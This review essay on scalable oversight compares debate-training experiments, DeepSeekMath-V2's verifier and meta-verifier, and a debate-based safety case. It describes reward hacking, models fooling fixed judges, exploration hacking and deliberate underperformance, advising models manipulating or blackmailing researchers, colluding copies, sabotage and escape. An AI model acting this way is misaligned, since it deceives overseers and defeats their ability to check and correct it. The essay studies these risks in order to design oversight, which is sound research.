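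An ordinary critic could be enough for the judge to rank a correct solution above a wrong one. Suppose the judge initially gives the wrong solution 0.9 and the correct one 0.7. An ordinary critique lowers these scores to 0.5 and 0.65, which puts the correct solution first. The strongest critique might lower them to 0.3 and 0.6, but the ranking would be the same.

In Google DeepMind's preliminary tests, by contrast, debate with fixed critics did no better than training without a critic, and the researchers concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator. Both findings could be right. Arcadia's method only chooses among solutions the model would have written anyway, one question at a time. In real training, the generator can gradually discover what a fixed critic overlooks and use it on every question. Arcadia acknowledges that its method can't detect such tricks and that its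 result on the critic is inconclusive. Its main tests covered only 28 questions, and stronger selection made the estimates noisier.

| | *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection among samples |
| Tasks | Maths with room to improve | Maths the model could mostly solve | Programming, visual puzzles, formal proofs |
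| Reasoning | Hidden, before each turn | At most 768 tokens | No hidden reasoning |
| Answers | Higher peak, which lasted | Improved | Improved when a critic was added |
| Judge | Reliable for longer | Increasingly fooled by the critic | Harder to exploit on two of three tasks |

All three experiments support adding a critic, but only the first shows a trained critic protecting the judge, and that protection depended on a word limit. Carro and colleagues still describe preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an open challenge.

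### What developers use in practice

Two papers from October 2026 appear to disagree about whether anyone uses scalable oversight protocols on real systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a frontier lab using them in production. But Li and colleagues write that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has relied on a "debate-like training protocol".

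The example they cite comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs and a verifier to criticise them. The verifier lists the flaws it finds and gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended on how close this score came to an expert's. That left a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score for an invented reason. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second critic, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became

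$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ checks the layout of the answer, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures agreement with the expert and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating. If a proof deserves 0 and the verifier gives it 0 because of a flaw that doesn't exist, $R_{\text{score}}$ is 1 but $R_{\text{meta}}$ can be 0, and so can the whole reward. On a set of test proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before.

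Shao and colleagues then trained the proof writer on the verifier's scores. As the proofs improved and their errors became harder to find, the researchers retrained the verifier on new examples. In the last two rounds, repeated checks by the verifier and meta-verifier replaced all human labelling. In spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements.

This resembles debate in that one model criticises another's work and a third examines the criticism. But the verifier is rewarded for accuracy rather than for winning, as a debater is, so it has no reason to attack a correct proof and doesn't need a word limit to stop it from overwhelming a judge. The method does need experts at the start who can mark proofs reliably, and scalable oversight is hardest where no such experts exist.

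The two papers are therefore compatible if "scalable oversight protocol" means something like debate before a weaker judge. With a broader definition, the claim that no lab uses one is harder to defend. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) presents OpenAI's code reviewer as scalable oversight in practice. This AI model reviews every change that the company's developers propose to its internal code, and over 80% of their reactions to it are positive. It is closer to the AI critiques used in recursive reward modelling than to debate. Positive reactions don't show how many bugs it misses. The reviewer is also part of the same Codex model that writes code, so it may have the same blind spots when reviewing as when writing.

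Companies may also use unpublished methods. The Google DeepMind researchers behind *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* expect developers to use current AI models as judges when they train the next generation, with people designing the rules and auditing the results. They present debate as a way to make those judges more reliable, but still consider it a research project. They plan to test it next on tasks with no automatic check.

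## Are the three properties necessary, or enough, for safe AI?

An oversight method can fall short on all three properties and still help produce safe AI if developers limit the AI's tasks and the damage it could do. A method with all three wouldn't be enough by itself, because a correct verdict makes an AI safer only if training or some other safeguard uses the verdict to improve the AI's behaviour.

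### The case for demanding standards

Christiano defends his standards mainly because researchers who settle for "probably good enough" have to guess how future AI will behave, and it is easy to guess too optimistically. For example, suppose an alignment technique works only if developers avoid a certain way of building AI. Researchers can see at once that this might be a handicap, but not how severe it will be. A technique that works in every situation they can foresee is also more likely to work in unforeseen ones.

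Competition is another reason. Developers could agree not to sacrifice safety for speed, but the more they have to give up for alignment, the harder such agreements are to reach and enforce, especially between countries.

If nobody can meet the standards, Christiano wants to know exactly why, because that would show which ones to relax. But researchers might spend years on this without finding out, even if ordinary systems turn out to be robust enough. They may also learn little about real AI systems by reasoning on paper.

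The history of debate is a partial answer to this objection. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the 2018 debate paper, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 how Beth Barnes's experiments revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments. She had people debate physics problems before a judge who hadn't seen the background. She fixed several other weaknesses in the rules but couldn't fix this one. Although the problem was found by experiment, theorists could then describe it exactly, and Li and colleagues proved how much checking some arguments require under any protocol of questions and answers. Christiano hoped to find obstacles of this kind. The proof doesn't show how often real AI systems will run into it.

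### Managing with less

Developers can relax each standard if they make the problem easier in some other way. If an AI answers only factual questions, developers don't need a method that captures what people would value on reflection. If mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, they can tolerate a judge who is sometimes fooled.

Extra cost matters less when developers aren't racing each other. Irving thinks even a temporary pause might let them use algorithms 2 to 10 times slower. The upper end of that range is well above the doubling of costs that Christiano guessed society could cope with.

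An oversight method might also be useful even if it doesn't work on arbitrarily powerful AI. For AI at or somewhat above human level, it could catch reward hacking that human reviewers would miss and make it harder for an AI to undermine the checks on its work. It could also improve work that is hard to check, such as philosophy, strategy and safety research. Researchers could then use that work to develop methods for stronger AI, perhaps ones that draw on what the AI knows, as the direct translator would.

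This more modest aim requires AI to stay near human level for long enough. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives a discouraging example from the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down.

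### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 that sets out what developers would need besides a good debate protocol.

In their scenario, a company uses two copies of an AI for its own AI research. One copy advises the researchers and can't run any code. The other works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. Both copies handle only factual and conceptual questions, not value judgements.

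The argument for the second copy has four steps:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium, so neither could gain much by arguing differently.
2. At such an equilibrium, the AI is wrong in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases.
3. The error rate stays below $\varepsilon$ while the company uses the AI, because training continues.
4. An AI with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

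The developers need a separate argument that the advising copy is safe, since it could manipulate or blackmail the researchers. They also have to show that the two copies can't secretly work together.

The second step, getting correct verdicts, relies most on the oversight method. People's judgements must reliably reward correct answers, and obfuscated arguments must not win. In 2025 UK AISI believed that prover-estimator debate would stop such arguments from winning, provided the arguments were stable. The corrected theorem of July 2026 covers only the average over a set of questions. This matters less here than elsewhere, because the safety case also relies on an average error rate. But Irving, one of the protocol's designers, said in 2026 that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

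The first step, reaching equilibrium, can fail even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose Bob knows that a waste haulier had no licence but never mentions it in any training debate. The judge never hears the objection, so training can't reward it, and the scores may level off as if the debaters had reached equilibrium. This is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it.

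To rule it out, developers need evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. UK AISI suggests training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If Alice won 80% of debates before and wins 79% afterwards, she was probably already arguing about as well as she could. If she now wins only 50%, her earlier success depended on Bob not trying his best objections. However, Bob might keep holding back during the test, and then Alice's win rate would stay high even though he had better objections.

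Another idea is to let a trusted model attempt a task many times and measure how much reward the best attempt earns. UK AISI expects that developers will also need new ways of looking inside models, and accepts that nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee. But it considers this a better-defined problem than detecting scheming, because developers only have to determine whether more reward was available.

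Training may fail to reach equilibrium even when models perform as well as they can. Computers can quickly solve simple games of this type when every strategy fits in a table, but a neural network's strategies don't fit in one. Resolution, the non-profit research organisation where Irving is now chief scientist, says that debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria. Guan and Hou's small models did not get close to an equilibrium.

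An AI that behaves well in training may not do so on new tasks. Irving recalls that Sparrow, an early DeepMind model, was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions, but readily wrote racist poems after the researchers also trained it on poetry. In the safety case, every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developers retrain the AI on the results at regular intervals. Because training continues while the AI is in use, the AI would gain little by behaving well only during training.

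As an additional check on the research papers, the developers hold several debates about each one and use it only if it passes them all. If a bad paper has an even chance of passing each debate, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten. This assumes that the debates' errors are independent, but a paper with a flaw the judge can't recognise could pass every time.

**Limiting the harm.** The last step depends on low stakes. Let $R$ be the most that a single bad decision can cost, and $K$ the number of decisions the AI makes before the developers retrain it. The most it can cost them before a correction is then

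$$K \times R$$

and this must be small compared with everything at stake. If a bad decision wastes at most £1,000 of computing time and the developers retrain after 500 decisions, they can lose at most £500,000. If a single decision could let the AI escape, $R$ is enormous and frequent retraining doesn't help.

An AI with a low average error rate can also make many of its errors at once. If the AI does 1,000 runs of 10,000 actions each, an error rate of 0.1% allows 10,000 bad actions, enough to fill one entire run with sabotage. The developers may catch this partway through by retraining, but they also rely on the isolated data centre, the resets and the checks on each paper.

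UK AISI also assumes that the AI is not extremely superhuman. That assumption may not hold for long, and isolation may become less reliable. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with over 100 contributors, reports that AI capabilities and behaviours that undermine control are already a major challenge for safety testing (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

| What the safety case assumes | Does one of the three properties cover it? |
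|---|---|
| Human judgements reward correct answers | Yes, faithfulness and robustness |
| Obfuscated arguments don't win | Yes, robustness |
| Debaters need only realistic computing power | Yes, scalability |
| The company can afford to debate every action | Yes, scalability |
| Neither debater holds back | Partly, since withholding an argument can mislead the judge, but the proofs assume a debater who argues well |
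| Training reaches equilibrium | No |
| The AI behaves as well in use as in training | No |
| A few bad actions can't do great harm | No |

The first assumption is easier to satisfy because the scenario leaves out value judgements. Getting AI advice on which risks a society should accept would require a much more faithful method. Even for the limited scenario, UK AISI doesn't think developers could make a strong case yet. It hopes they eventually could, and suggests combining the case with independent evidence, such as tests of the AI's behaviour or studies of its internal workings.

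### Do small flaws shrink or grow?

In August 2026 Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align superintelligence. Irving strongly disagreed.

Yudkowsky gives his reasons in *The Problem*, which he wrote with Bensinger and others. It argues that AI won't stop at human level, that superintelligent AI will very probably pursue goals, and that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones. It concludes that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. If it is right about the goals, more accurate verdicts alone might achieve little.

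Irving accepts much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that an AI able to plan will recognize that gathering power and resources is useful. He also said he knows of no strong argument that an AI that cheats in small ways would behave well once it could do great harm, and that nobody can currently prove that an oversight protocol would work on superintelligence, even in a toy setting.

Irving draws a different lesson about oversight from Go. If developers train a program only to beat an opponent of fixed strength, it learns tricks that work on that opponent but loses badly to a strong player. Irving, a good amateur, notices the same bad habits in his own play after too many games against weak players. Wang's maths models similarly learned tricks that worked on their fixed judge.

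Irving hopes that good behaviour may be self-correcting. AI companies already use models to help supervise training. A perfectly aligned superintelligence could presumably supervise the training of its weaker predecessors, perhaps even with today's algorithms. Developers have to work in the opposite order, so they need each imperfect model to help produce a better one. Irving thinks this could happen if training starts close enough to good behaviour. If it starts too far away, or if the algorithm has no good equilibrium, the flaws could grow with each round.

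The earlier calculation about voting in amplification also had such a threshold, but it covered only random mistakes. Nobody knows whether an AI's goals have a similar threshold or where it would be. Yudkowsky and his co-authors in effect expect training to start on the wrong side of it.

The experiments with amplification puzzles and book summaries can't settle this, because neither involved an AI with goals of its own.

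Irving's hope therefore gives developers a reason to investigate self-correction, but not to rely on it. He himself says the right time to slow AI development is now.

### Better oversight can make AI more capable

Developers can already train AI on tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing programs that must pass a test. Oversight methods are meant to supply a good training signal for all other tasks, so they could also help AI become more capable.

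Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years, and his main uncertainty is whether AI will become good at tasks without a clear right answer. He believes, without inside knowledge, that AI companies have used models to judge such tasks since OpenAI's o1, and that this works for a while before breaking down. A protocol that kept the judge reliable for longer would delay the breakdown. In the maths experiment with a critic, the more reliable judge also led to a more capable generator.

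A developer could go on training an AI with an oversight method past the point where the method stops working. The reward might keep rising, as it did in the maths experiments after accuracy began to fall. The method would then have helped to create an AI that it couldn't oversee.

Oversight can also become too complicated for people to follow. Bengio and colleagues warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so people "may struggle to understand and verify the system of oversight itself". They call for research on how to verify oversight delegated to AI. A method is scalable partly because it saves human effort, but people who read less of the evidence have fewer chances to notice that their AI judges have started to fail.

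Weaker oversight still wouldn't be safer, because companies have strong commercial reasons to train AI on tasks that are hard to grade, and with a poor judge they would reward more answers that only look right. The objection is stronger against using every improvement in oversight to train a more powerful AI straight away. Developers could instead use some improvements to check existing models more thoroughly.

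### Combining uncertain methods

According to Patel's summary of the November 2026 interview, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help with the next few generations of models. Beyond that, the hope is that AI will work out the rest during a period of very rapid progress. People would then have to tell good alignment research from bad. Such research is difficult to judge, and judging it is one of the main uses for oversight of AI near human level.

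Resolution likewise knows of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone, and plans to pursue many at once. How much this helps depends on whether they would fail for the same reasons. Suppose there are five approaches, each with a 30% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

Now suppose all five also depend on one assumption that has an even chance of being true. Each approach then has a 60% chance if the assumption holds and none if it doesn't, which still makes 30% overall. The chance that at least one works falls to

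$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.4^5) \approx 49\%$$

When developers use debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling for training, they need a training signal that the AI can't exploit and a model that doesn't deliberately underperform. Because these methods share those assumptions, adding a second oversight protocol may protect less than adding a safeguard that works differently, such as examining the model's internal activity or limiting what it can do without human approval.
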